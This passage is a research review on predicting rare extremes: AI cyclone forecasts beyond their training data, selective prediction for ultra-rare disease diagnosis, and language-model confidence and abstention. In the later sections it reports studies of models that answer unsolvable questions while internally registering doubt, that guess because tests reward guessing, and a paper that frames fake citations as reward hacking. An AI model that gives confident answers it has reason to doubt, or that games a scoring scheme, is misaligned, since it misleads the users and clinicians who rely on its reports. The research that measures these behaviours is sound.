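Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether FourCastNet, an earlier AI weather model, could predict cyclones stronger than any in its training data. Stronger storms have lower central pressure, so the researchers deleted all the training data in which air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed nearly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones. They retrained the model from scratch and tested it on 20 Category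 5 storms, whose pressures fell below 970 hectopascals. For comparison, they trained another version with the same amount of data removed but the strong storms kept.

The comparison version forecast the strong storms fairly well, but the version trained without them barely predicted central pressures below 980 hPa. When Sun and colleagues started the second version's forecast from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken. A forecaster would have had no warning of the failure, because the forecast looked normal for a moderate storm and the two versions were equally good at predicting everyday weather.

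The model did much better when Sun and colleagues deleted strong storms from only one ocean. It could then apply what it had learned from cyclones in other oceans, though not as well as a model trained on all the data. Deep low-pressure systems outside the tropics didn't help, because different physical processes drive them. The results for heat may be so much better because most heat records probably have similar events somewhere in the training data, while the Category 5 storms had none.

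More recent models have improved unevenly. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, on cyclones from 2025. For about 90% of the 41 storms that could be compared, FGN gave the storm's actual position a higher probability than the European Centre's physics-based ensemble did. But FGN still underestimated peak winds, while the ensemble stayed within about 10% of the reference values. A cyclone's path depends mostly on large-scale winds that are not rare, so forecasting the path well requires less extrapolation than forecasting intensity well.

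A generative model called StormGen is the best evidence that AI can go beyond its training data. Tsao and colleagues trained it on rainfall over southeast Texas, leaving out the 96 most extreme storm records, including Harvey's. It then generated 32 possible continuations of each missing storm from the storm's first hours. For a typical storm, about a third of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both the true duration and the true peak intensity. StormGen can therefore generate plausible storms of unseen size, which is useful for testing flood defences. But because the researchers had instructed it to produce an extreme storm each time, the result doesn't show that it can predict when one will occur or how often to expect one.

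Generated extreme events could also fill the gap in training data. Zhang and colleagues and Sun and colleagues recommend producing them with physics-based models, whose equations limit how unrealistic the events can be. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used a weather model to search for small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona that would make it worse. They found a storm that followed a path like Hurricane Sandy's, with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower. Their model is too coarse to represent a hurricane's core, and they don't know how much that matters.

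### Events with no series to extrapolate

All these methods start from a quantity that people have measured many times. Extreme value theory needs many moderately large measurements of that quantity, taken under conditions that haven't changed much. The weather models need either decades of data or equations that describe the process.

A power company could fit a Pareto curve to the number of homes cut off in past outages and estimate how often half a city will lose power. That estimate can't predict how a robotaxi will behave in a city-wide blackout, when the traffic lights, the mobile network and the way other people drive all change on the same evening. The car's earlier drives are not smaller blackouts, so there is no threshold to set and no ξ to estimate, and nobody has equations for how a city's drivers behave in a blackout.

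Engineers can simulate a blackout, as Hakim and Agrawal simulated a hurricane. But the simulated drivers will behave as the engineers assume real drivers would, and without a real blackout to compare against, they can't measure how wrong that assumption is.

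## Choosing which answers to give: selective prediction on ultra-rare diseases

There is usually more evidence about an ultra-rare disease than about a first blackout, because somebody has described the disease and diagnosed at least a few patients. A program that is usually wrong about such diseases may still be right about some patients. In selective prediction, the program answers only when a confidence score passes a threshold. The aim is to answer for the patients it would get right and leave the others to a specialist.

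### Weighing a wrong answer against a review

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best possible rule for rejecting doubtful cases, following earlier work on machines that recognise characters. The rule compares the cost of a wrong answer with the cost of passing the case on. The system should answer only if

(chance of being wrong) × (cost of a wrong answer) < (cost of passing the case on).

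If a wrong diagnosis does ten times as much harm as the delay and expense of a specialist's review, the program should answer whenever its chance of being wrong is below 10%. When a patient's top diagnosis has an 85% chance of being right, the expected harm from answering is 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 times that of a review, so the program should refer the case to a specialist.

These costs are often hard to state. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of setting them for a car's autopilot that can disengage itself. A hospital might find it easier to choose a maximum error rate or the number of cases its specialists can review. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) credits Chow with also solving the version that caps the number of reviews. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*,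 proved that all these versions lead to the same kind of rule. The system answers every case whose chance of error is below some threshold and refers every case above it, choosing at random if necessary for cases exactly on the threshold.

A maximum error rate limits the average risk across the patients a program answers for, so some of them can face a much higher risk. Suppose a program has a 2% chance of error on each of 80 patients and a 15% chance on each of 20 others. If it answers for all 100, it will make 4.6 errors on average, which is within a 5% limit. Under the cost rule above, it would have declined to answer for the last 20.

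Every version needs the true chance of error for each case, and in the tail a program's estimate of that can be far off.

### Only the order matters

Ranking the solved cases from most to least confident shows how useful a confidence score is. If the program answers only the cases above a given point in the ranking, the share of all cases it answers is the answer rate, and the share of those answers that are right is the selective accuracy. Plotting selective accuracy against answer rate shows every trade-off the score allows. If the score is any good, accuracy is high for the most confident cases and falls towards the program's ordinary accuracy as it answers more of them.

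The curve depends only on the order of the cases, so recalibration that keeps the order leaves the curve unchanged. The imaginary model described earlier, which gave 85% confidence to every right answer and 42% to every wrong one, was badly calibrated but has a perfect curve. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, tested the effect of recalibration on image classifiers. Temperature scaling, the most common method, can reorder cases slightly. It made the stated confidence much more accurate but barely changed the curve. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks helped most, because it changed which cases came first. The curves also fell further below the ideal as test images became less like the training images, which is worrying for any program used on unfamiliar diseases.

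### A guarantee from counting errors

A curve drawn from a limited number of cases is uncertain, so a threshold that looks safe may not be. Geifman and El-Yaniv dealt with this by extending the zero-error bound to samples that contain errors. If a threshold lets the system answer *m* calibration cases and *k* of the answers are wrong, the upper limit on the true error rate is the value *b* that solves

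Σ (from *j* = 0 to *k*) C(*m*, *j*) *b*^*j* (1 − *b*)^(*m* − *j*) = δ,

where C(*m*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* cases out of *m*, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. The left side is the probability of seeing *k* errors or fewer if the true error rate is *b*. With no errors, it reduces to (1 − *b*)^*m* = δ, the equation behind the zero-error bound.

Their method starts with a middling threshold and makes it stricter if the limit is above the target error rate, or laxer if it is below. It repeats this until one threshold remains. Each try is another chance to be misled by luck, so the method divides δ among the tries. On ImageNet, the classifier answered for almost 60% of images, and the method guaranteed with 99.9% confidence that the right label would be missing from the classifier's top five for at most 2% of answered images. *Learn then Test* (2021) later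 used the same binomial calculation in a more general method.

That guarantee used about 25,000 labelled images. With far fewer cases, the limit may stay above the target even when the system is good enough. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated how many answered cases a team needs for an 80% chance of passing. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 10% when it is really 5%, the team needs 179 answered cases. To show this for 50 groups at once, such as 50 diseases, it needs 450 in each group. If the true error rate is 9%, it needs 13,407 in each group, because 9% is much harder to distinguish from 10% than 5% is.

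Even a valid guarantee covers only the error rate in a population like the calibration sample. It does not apply to individual images or to arbitrary distribution shift, as *ShiftGuard* (2026) cautions about its own guarantee. A system could also keep its error rate low by answering almost no cases, so the certificate in Yu and Liu's *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) sets both a minimum answer rate and a maximum error.

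### Confidence can't create right answers

Before collecting thousands of cases, a team can check whether its target is possible at all. Suppose a program is right about a fraction *p* of *N* patients and answers for a fraction *c* of them. It has *pN* right answers in total and gives *cN* answers. The number of right answers among those it gives can't exceed either figure, and dividing by *cN* gives

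selective accuracy ≤ min(1, *p*/*c*).

If a program is right about 46 of 1,000 patients and answers for 100, at most 46 of those answers can be right, even with a perfect confidence score, because a better score can only rank the right answers higher. To be right at least half the time, the program could answer for no more than 92 patients. If the target is beyond these limits, the team needs a more accurate program, a lower target, a lower answer rate or permission to give several diagnoses per patient.

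Researchers have long measured confidence scores against the ceiling. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) used it to ask whether selective prediction can work for ultra-rare diseases. They took patient records from Phenopacket Store, a public collection of 10,374 published cases. Each record gives the confirmed diagnosis and lists the patient's findings, such as seizures or short stature, in a standard vocabulary. They gave language models the findings for a random sample of 2,000 patients. For each patient, the models returned up to five ranked diseases, with a confidence for each disease.

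Jiang and colleagues then grouped the 2,000 patients by how common their disease is. The "ultra-rare" group contains 939 patients whose diseases affect fewer than one person in 100,000, a looser threshold than the one in a million that Nguyen and colleagues used. The "less-rare" group contains patients whose diseases affect at least one person in 100,000. The remaining patients have diseases of undocumented prevalence.

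| System | Right disease first, less-rare | Right disease first, ultra-rare | Ceiling on ultra-rare accuracy at a 10% answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight small open language models | 7.2–40.6% | 0.7–4.6% | 7–46% |
| Five medical language models | 35.6–46.9% | 3.6–7.6% | 36–76% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.2% | 18.6% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning | 49.5% | 22.4% | 100% |
| Exomiser (ranks genes) | 21.2% | 13.3% | 100% |
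| Phenotype retriever | 31.4% | 25.6% | 100% |

None of the eight small models, which a hospital could run on its own computers, can reach 50% accuracy while answering for a tenth of ultra-rare patients. Three of the five medical models can't either. If success means including the right disease in a list of five, the ceiling still rules out four of the small models.

A model may miss an accuracy target even when the target is below the ceiling. At an answer rate of 2–3%, the ceiling for Llama-3.1-8B is 100%, but only about 11% of its most confident answers were right. The larger DeepSeek models did much better, and their stated confidence was about as useful for choosing answers as the best outside signal, at least when ties were broken in their favour. Jiang and colleagues tested no closed models, so 22.4% isn't an upper limit for language models in general.

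The fall in accuracy from less-rare to ultra-rare diseases is less steep than it looks. One well-known disease, neurofibromatosis type 1, accounts for about a third of the less-rare patients in the full collection. When every disease counts equally, the language models' accuracy on less-rare diseases drops from about 40% to about 10%. Their accuracy on ultra-rare diseases is still only 1.3–4.9% for the small models. The gain from reasoning is also overstated, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning returned usable answers for only 849 of the 939 patients, and the missing patients were harder cases. On patients for whom the model gave an answer both with and without reasoning, reasoning added only 1.9 points.

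### How good is the retriever?

The phenotype retriever, which is not a language model, was the most accurate system on ultra-rare diseases. It compares a patient's findings with written profiles of 8,553 diseases and adds up the matches, giving more weight to findings that few diseases share. It beat the small models by a wide margin, but its lead over the DeepSeek models could be due to chance.

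The retriever's accuracy is also hard to measure, because the disease profiles and the patient records often come from the same publications. When one paper supplied both, the retriever is partly matching the patient with themselves. This was possible for 61% of the ultra-rare cases. Without correction, the retriever ranked the right disease first in 49.4% of them. Jiang and colleagues then removed every finding from the right disease's profile that rested only on the patient's own paper, and accuracy fell to 25.6%. When they removed every finding that the paper supported, even if other papers supported it too, accuracy fell to 5.2%.

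The stricter correction removes too much, since it discards findings that other doctors had established. The milder one probably removes too little, because one curator's account created 98.7% of the patient records and the same person wrote many of the disease profiles. Jiang and colleagues therefore treat 5.2–25.6% as the plausible range. At 5.2%, the retriever is well behind the DeepSeek models and beats only the weaker small models. The comparison is also uneven, because nobody removed the same published cases from the language models' training data.

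The retriever's true accuracy seems to be nearer the top of the range. It was right for 23.0% of 243 independent patients with ultra-rare diseases from three German and Canadian cohorts. But its accuracy varied from 0% in a cohort of 27 patients to 54% in a cohort of 39, so a hospital can't assume it will get the average.

### The top score and the gap

The retriever gets 25.6% of its answers right, so it could in principle answer for a tenth of the patients without error if its confidence score ranked its right answers above its wrong ones. Most systems use the score of the top-ranked candidate as their confidence score. This works badly for the retriever because its score adds up matches, so a patient with many recorded findings gets a high score for many diseases, whether or not the top one is right.

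Take three imaginary patients:

| Patient | Recorded findings | Best score | Second-best score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 15 | 41 | 40 | 1 |
| Ben | 6 | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| Carla | 6 | 10 | 1 | 9 |

Ana has the highest top score, but two diseases fit her almost equally well. Ben's top disease is more likely to be right because it scores far above the second. The gap between a patient's two best scores reflects this difference, unlike the top score alone.

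Jiang and colleagues write the score of disease *d* for patient *x* as

*s*(*d*, *x*) = *b*(*x*) + *r*(*d*, *x*),

where *b*(*x*) is a level shared by all of the patient's candidates and *r*(*d*, *x*) is what distinguishes one candidate from another. The gap is then

*s*₁ − *s*₂ = (*b* + *r*₁) − (*b* + *r*₂) = *r*₁ − *r*₂,

so the shared level cancels out. This helps if the level mostly reflects how many findings somebody recorded.

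But the level can also show whether any candidate fits. Carla has as many findings as Ben, yet her scores are all 8 points lower. Perhaps her disease isn't on the list, and the top candidate is only the least bad match. Her gap is the same as Ben's, so a system that uses only the gap would be equally confident about both. Other comparisons among the candidates don't help. Subtracting the average score from the top score, for example, also cancels *b*(*x*). To detect Carla's problem, the system needs information from outside the list, such as an estimate of how high a patient with six findings should normally score.

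### Testing the two signals

The gap was much better than the retriever's top score at identifying right answers on ultra-rare diseases. When Jiang and colleagues used the top score to select the most confident 10% of ultra-rare patients in the full collection, 45.8% of the answers were right, compared with 81.0% when they used the gap. Subtracting an estimate of each patient's shared level from the top score raised its result to 80.3%. This supports their explanation, although they picked the best setting for the estimate after seeing the results. Cancelling the shared level isn't enough on its own, since subtracting the average score from the top score also cancels it but reached only 47.9%.

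Exomiser, which clinicians already use, showed the same pattern, with lower accuracy. It ranked the right gene first for 13.3% of the ultra-rare patients. Among the 10% of patients with the largest gap, it was right for 29.0% (95% confidence interval 17.7–42.7%). Its top score did not identify a unique top 10%, because 228 patients were tied at the cut-off. Accuracy would range from 0% to 4.3%, depending on which of the tied patients a user picked.

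Selecting answers by the gap more than doubled Exomiser's accuracy, but about seven in ten of the selected answers were still wrong. Jiang and colleagues ran the program on symptoms alone. Clinics normally also give it the patient's genetic variants, which can break ties. The result shows which signal is better for symptom matching, but it is a poor guide to how well Exomiser works in a clinic.

The right disease was always on the list in these tests, so they could not show whether the gap would fail to flag a missing diagnosis. Jiang and colleagues tested this with a search engine that finds scientific abstracts relevant to a claim. They deleted a random quarter of the abstracts, which left 24% of the claims with no relevant abstract. The gap was better than the top score at predicting whether the top result was right (AUROC of 83% versus 75%), but worse at predicting whether any relevant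 abstract was left (68% versus 72%).

A similar test matched disease names in medical texts to a database with a quarter of its entries deleted. One of the matching programs adds up the weights of shared words, so names with many unusual words get high scores across the database. Jiang and colleagues had predicted that the gap would be worse than the top score at detecting missing entries, but with this program it was better, at 72% against 66%, because the word weights obscured the useful part of the top score. Subtracting the total weight of the words in the name raised the top score's result to 77%. So the gap discards useful information about missing answers, but a raw top score may obscure it.

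Wagner (2026) found in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* that five language models' confidence in their answers helped separate questions they got right from questions they got wrong, but barely separated the ones they got wrong from questions that had no answer.

### Why unlabelled scores can't settle the choice

Jiang and colleagues prove that a hospital with a new diagnostic program cannot tell which signal is better from the program's scores alone, without confirmed diagnoses. Their proof is an example simple enough to give in full.

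Draw two independent random numbers, *U* and *V*, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. Let the top candidate's score be *U* and the second candidate's score be *U* − *V*. The top score is then *U* and the gap is *V*. Now imagine two worlds that produce exactly these scores:

- In world A, the top candidate is right whenever *V* is above 0.5.
- In world B, the top candidate is right whenever *U* is above 0.5.

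The program is right half the time in both worlds. Suppose it answers only the half of the cases in which it is most confident, judging confidence by either the gap or the top score. In world A, every answer is right if it uses the gap, but only 50% are right if it uses the top score, because *U* is unrelated to whether an answer is right. In world B, the results are swapped. The scores are statistically identical in the two worlds, so the hospital can't work out which world it is in from the scores alone.

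The proof does not rule out methods that use other information, such as the patients' findings or the way the program computes its scores. But choosing a signal from the scores requires some cases with known answers.

The problem also occurs with a real program, LIRICAL. For each disease, it reports a likelihood ratio and a probability, which rank the diseases in the same order. The gap's AUROC was 5.6 points higher than the top score's on the likelihood ratios but 28.1 points lower on the probabilities. A hospital that had correctly chosen the gap for the likelihood ratios would therefore have been wrong to use it for the probabilities. For 80% of the patients, the top probability was close to its maximum, so the gap had lost much of its meaning.

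### How many patients a guarantee would take

The retriever's 81.0% was measured on past cases. Jiang and colleagues estimate that a team would need about 2,660 answered cases to certify 80% accuracy on future cases with 90% confidence. At an answer rate of 10%, the team would need about 26,600 patients with diagnosed ultra-rare diseases. All of Phenopacket Store has 4,780, and the Undiagnosed Diseases Network has evaluated only 3,334 people in total.

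The number is so large because 81% is barely above 80%. The same difficulty raised Priye and colleagues' requirement to 13,407. Promising 70% accuracy would take only about 50 answered cases, or 500 patients. A disease group with a few hundred patients may therefore be large enough to support a lower promise, even if it is too small for 80%.

Even these figures assume that patients are independent, as does *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026), which certifies thresholds for clinical language models. Patients with the same disease tend to get the same result, because the retriever either has a good profile for that disease or doesn't. Jiang and colleagues put the correlation within a disease at 0.55 to 0.70. By the formula for grouped cases given earlier, the 939 ultra-rare patients provided only about as much information as 270 to 320 independent ones.

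New diseases are a more serious problem, because they break exchangeability. Jiang and colleagues tested a conformal method designed to allow for clustering. It exceeded its promised error rate in 13–23% of trials when they split patients at random, and in 11–44% when they kept whole diseases out of the calibration data. The second test is more realistic, since any clinic that sees patients with ultra-rare diseases will keep meeting diseases missing from its calibration data.

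A clinic also can't apply a threshold to ultra-rare patients alone, because it doesn't know who they are until it has diagnosed them. With one threshold for all 2,000 patients, the retriever answered only the tenth of cases where it was most confident. Its accuracy on those was 71.0% (95% confidence interval 58.8–79.9%), so 58 of its 200 answers were wrong. Fifteen of the 58 would still have led doctors to a suitable genetic test. But in seven of those, the suggested disease was a dominant form and the true one recessive, or the reverse. In one case, the patient had the recessive form of Robinow syndrome and the retriever named the dominant form. Even if doctors ordered the right test, the family could get the wrong estimate of the risk to future children until the result came back.

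Patient records in a clinic will usually also be less complete than the published ones, because the published records list findings written up after the diagnosis. When Jiang and colleagues deleted the most informative 30% of each patient's findings, accuracy on the tenth of ultra-rare disease patients with the most confident predictions fell from 83% to 62%. Deleting half cut it to 40%.

### Who gets a confident answer

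In the sample of 2,000 patients, 217 had only one or two recorded findings, and the system marked none of its answers for them as confident. For patients with more than 15 findings, it marked 24.6% of its answers as confident.

Even with so little information, the retriever ranked the right disease first for 19.4% of these patients, compared with 24.0% of patients with eight to eleven findings. Those with few findings miss out mainly because the gap tends to grow with the number of findings, so theirs is almost never large enough. They are likely to be on their first visit, seeing a generalist, or at a hospital that doesn't record symptoms in detail. Under Jiang and colleagues' proposal, they would still get the ranked list of diseases, but without the mark of confidence, and doctors may take its absence as a bad sign.

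Unequal effects of this kind are common in selective prediction. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studied five collections of photographs, X-rays and texts. Answering fewer cases raised average accuracy in all five, but usually helped most in groups whose accuracy was already high. In judging whether one sentence follows from another, halving the answer rate raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst-off group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. In recognising hair colour, answering fewer cases lowered accuracy for the worst-off group, because the model was most confident in its wrong answers for that group.

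The X-ray task shows how this can happen in medicine. The model had to detect fluid around the lungs, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. Models can learn to look for the tube and then miss the fluid in patients who don't have one yet, the patients who most need a diagnosis. Raising the confidence threshold sometimes improved accuracy for this group and sometimes reduced it. Jones and colleagues got better results by training models to be about equally accurate for every group when they answer every case. That requires knowing which group each training case belongs to and having enough cases in each.

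The patients at a disadvantage with the retriever are easy to identify by counting the findings in their records. Jiang and colleagues tried correcting the top score for how much information each record contained, so that a long record would no longer be an advantage. Among the tenth of ultra-rare disease patients with the most confident answers, the best correction gave 70.7% accuracy, compared with 81.0% when confidence was measured by the gap. Using the fairer measure would therefore mean about ten more wrong answers for every 100 patients given an answer.

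## Stated confidence and abstention in language models

Unlike the phenotype retriever, which gives every disease a score, a language model produces text, so a hospital that wants only the model's confident answers must first find a way to measure confidence. Several methods exist, but each can fail when few or no documents mention the fact in question.

### Four sources of a confidence score

A language model builds its answer from tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives a confidence score, which measures how likely the model was to write exactly that answer. Some methods use the probability of the least likely token instead. Both scores measure how likely the wording is, which can differ from how likely the answer is to be true. A rare disease with several names can get a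 low score for each of them even when it is the right diagnosis, while a common disease can get a high score because its name appears often in medical writing. Later training can also distort the probabilities. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, whose probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning but not afterward.

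A user can also ask the model for a percentage, but that number is just more generated text. In Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026), the researcher Maximin Lange describes a model that gave the same numeric confidence for a textbook case as for a patient from a context missing from its training. Unprompted hedges such as "possibly" are no more reliable. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested models on questions that lacked a key detail. The models guessed about two-thirds of the time, and their hedging distinguished right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance.

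Another method is to ask a model the same question several times and measure how well the answers agree. A refinement called semantic entropy first groups answers that mean the same thing. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different dates, all wrong, so the disagreement showed that it was guessing. But when they asked it ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 every time, though there is only one. Similarly, if a patient has a rare disease that resembles a common one, a model could name the common disease every time.

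Researchers can also train models to assess their own abilities. Some fit a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether an answer is right. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) instead trained models to choose, before answering, between solving a problem and passing it to a stronger system. They used five attempts at each training problem to judge whether the model could solve it, then used reinforcement learning to reward choices that matched. On maths problems, this raised the score of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, from 0.51 to 0.80 on a measure that gives both choices equal weight. Agreement among five full answers scored 0.78 and the lowest token probability scored 0.76, so the main benefit over these methods was that the model could choose without first writing out solutions. Training needs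 problems with known answers, which undocumented diseases lack, so the skill would have to carry over from better-known diseases.

All four methods assume that the model contains information that distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that this information is often missing even from the model's internal state. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally register when a problem is unsolvable but answer it anyway. Both can be true, because a maths problem with a missing number is visibly incomplete, whereas a question about an obscure disease can look complete even if the model has learned nothing about it.

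Hallucination detection methods may also flag abstentions more readily than errors. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) re-tested 14 such methods on two models and found that the methods gave "I don't know" higher hallucination scores than confident errors.

### Errors from facts the training text leaves out

Kalai and colleagues explain why a language model makes such errors, starting with a base model, which has learned only to imitate a large body of text. Some facts follow no pattern. Knowing a million birthdays doesn't help anyone work out another, so if the text never mentions a person's birthday, the model has about one chance in 365 of guessing it correctly.

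"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses Good–Turing estimation, which takes the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text as an estimate of how often a model will be asked about facts missing from that text. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The errors need not be on the facts seen once, which the model may remember perfectly well.

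The exact result holds with 99% probability:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

Here *s* is the share of training examples whose question appears only once, *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question (364 for birthdays), and *N* is the number of training examples. With a million examples, the third term is 12 percentage points, so an *s* of 20% guarantees an error rate of only about 8%. With 10,000 examples, the term is 90 points, which makes the bound useless. The theorem guarantees nothing for a small collection of facts about rare diseases, although the reasoning behind it still applies.

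The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It compares the total probability that the model and the training text give to the statements the model rates as likely. Ordinary training pushes δ towards zero, because otherwise the model could fit the text better by scaling those probabilities up or down. But a program that looks up answers in a fixed database, and otherwise replies "I don't know", never makes an error. This is consistent with the bound because the program's δ is large. The theorem therefore applies to calibrated base models, and later training could in principle remove the errors. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gave an earlier version of the bound that did not account for "I don't know" answers.

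### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that these errors persist because of how developers test models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a one-in-365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined in 2025, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

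They propose that each question should state a confidence target *t* and that a wrong answer should cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive exactly when *p* is above *t*. This is Chow's cost rule in the form of an exam. At a target of 80%, a wrong answer costs 4 points. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others. By guessing, it raises its ordinary score from 60 to 64, but under the penalty its score falls from 60 to −80.

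*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) applied the 4-point penalty to commercial systems that look up documents before answering. The systems were not told about the penalty, so that the results would reflect their normal behavior. Other 2026 studies score abstention differently. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that overall accuracy counts an abstention as a wrong answer, while a hallucination rate counts it as a right one. Subtracting the hallucination rate from accuracy scores an abstention halfway between a right and a wrong answer. A model's rank can therefore depend on which score a developer publishes.

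Penalizing wrong answers may not be enough to prevent them. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues attribute wrong answers to both missing knowledge and the incentive to guess, but do not separate the two causes by experiment. If the cause is missing knowledge that the model can't detect, a penalty won't help much, because a model that is 95% confident in a wrong answer will still give it when the confidence threshold for answering is 80%.

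### How often models abstain

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions have no known answer, while others rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, concern recent events or omit essential information. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. The researchers created some of the maths and science questions by deleting the background information from ordinary exam problems. They counted any reply that avoided a definite answer as an abstention, including a request for the missing detail.

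Abstention rates ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on MediQ, a medical dataset with incomplete patient information. Larger models did hardly better than smaller ones. A small language model judged the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. The benchmark therefore can't reliably distinguish models that differ by a few points, but judging errors are less likely to account for the near-zero results.

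Two models fine-tuned for reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They often expressed doubt while working through a problem and then gave a definite answer. Kirichenko and colleagues also compared published versions of Tülu 3, an open model, from each stage of its training. The early stages increased abstention for most kinds of question, but the last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, reduced it. This supports the incentive argument because the last stage rewarded correctness, but the evidence comes from only one training recipe. An instruction describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models.

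AbstentionBench tested no models newer than early 2025. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, including a later one, GPT-5.2, on three sets of medical questions. Two sets come from Indian and US medical exams, and the third from difficult real cases published by *JAMA* and its sister journals. The researchers replaced the right answer option with "None of the above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance".

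When the options for the *JAMA* cases were three wrong answers and "None of the above", GPT-4o chose "None of the above" about 30% of the time and GPT-5.2 about 50%, compared with 25% expected by chance. When a different option replaced "None of the above", GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" 25% of the time and "I need assistance" 20% of the time. When "None of the above" and "I don't know" were both available, the 17 models on average chose "I don't know" for 5% of these cases and a wrong diagnosis for 71%.

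Guo and colleagues call the gap between a model's accuracy and its abstention rate the "humility deficit" and report that it generally widens as models grow. This measure is misleading because it rises whenever accuracy improves faster than abstention, even if both improve. A model that picks every answer at random has no deficit. The low abstention rates themselves are better evidence of a problem. GPT-5.2 abstained more often than GPT-4o in the paper's own figures, although Guo and colleagues write that it abstained least of all the models.

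### Deciding, asking or deferring

Abstaining doesn't settle what should happen next. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave models those three choices. One of their example patients is a 32-year-old man who is short of breath and wheezes when he breathes out. The model has no other information about him, and it has a fixed list of possible diseases, including laryngitis, whooping cough and a flare-up of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

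If the model decides, it must name one of the diseases based on two symptoms that many lung conditions share. If it asks, it picks one question that his record can answer, perhaps whether he has had similar attacks before. After seeing the answer, it must decide or defer. If it defers at the start, a clinician takes over without a diagnosis from the model.

For this man, asking more questions makes sense if there is time and an answer could change the diagnosis. But if he has an ultra-rare lung disease that isn't on the list, no answer could lead the model to the right diagnosis. More answers would describe him better, but asking would only delay the handover, and any diagnosis the model chose would be wrong.

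Yang and Wu used 50 synthetic patients and showed the models 25%, 50%, 75% or all of each patient's record, making 200 cases. The models behaved very differently:

| Model | Decided | Asked | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.5% | 65.0% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65.0% | 33.5% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.5% | 21.0% | 25.5% |

Qwen asked for more information in half of the cases where it already had the full record. The questions it chose also weren't clearly more useful than random ones. It diagnosed 43.8% of cases correctly after an answer to its own question and 38.1% after an answer to a random question, a difference that could be due to chance. When it gave a diagnosis, its accuracy was about the same in both conditions (64.8% and 66.7%, respectively).

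With only two choices, deciding or abstaining, Qwen gave a diagnosis in 68.5% of cases and a wrong diagnosis in 16% of all cases. With three choices, it gave a diagnosis in 54% of cases, but wrong diagnoses fell only to 15% of all cases. If doctors had to take every undecided case, they would see 14.5 more patients for each wrong diagnosis avoided, and the one-point improvement could be chance. In cases where the full record was available, wrong diagnoses fell from 18% to 4%, but largely because Qwen ended half of those cases by asking for information that didn't exist.

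Getting models to ask questions more often is fairly easy. Managed Healthcare Executive reports that BODHI, a framework that Lange helped develop, raised one model's rate of appropriate clarifying questions from under 8% to 97%. Yang and Wu's results suggest that it is harder to get models to choose a useful question and know when to stop asking.

### Waiting for more evidence

In an emergency, an assistant may have to listen while others ask the questions. Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh (2026), in *DoC*, trained Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, to follow a medical conversation and choose when to name a diagnosis. They use "defer" to mean waiting for the conversation to continue, not handing the case to someone else.

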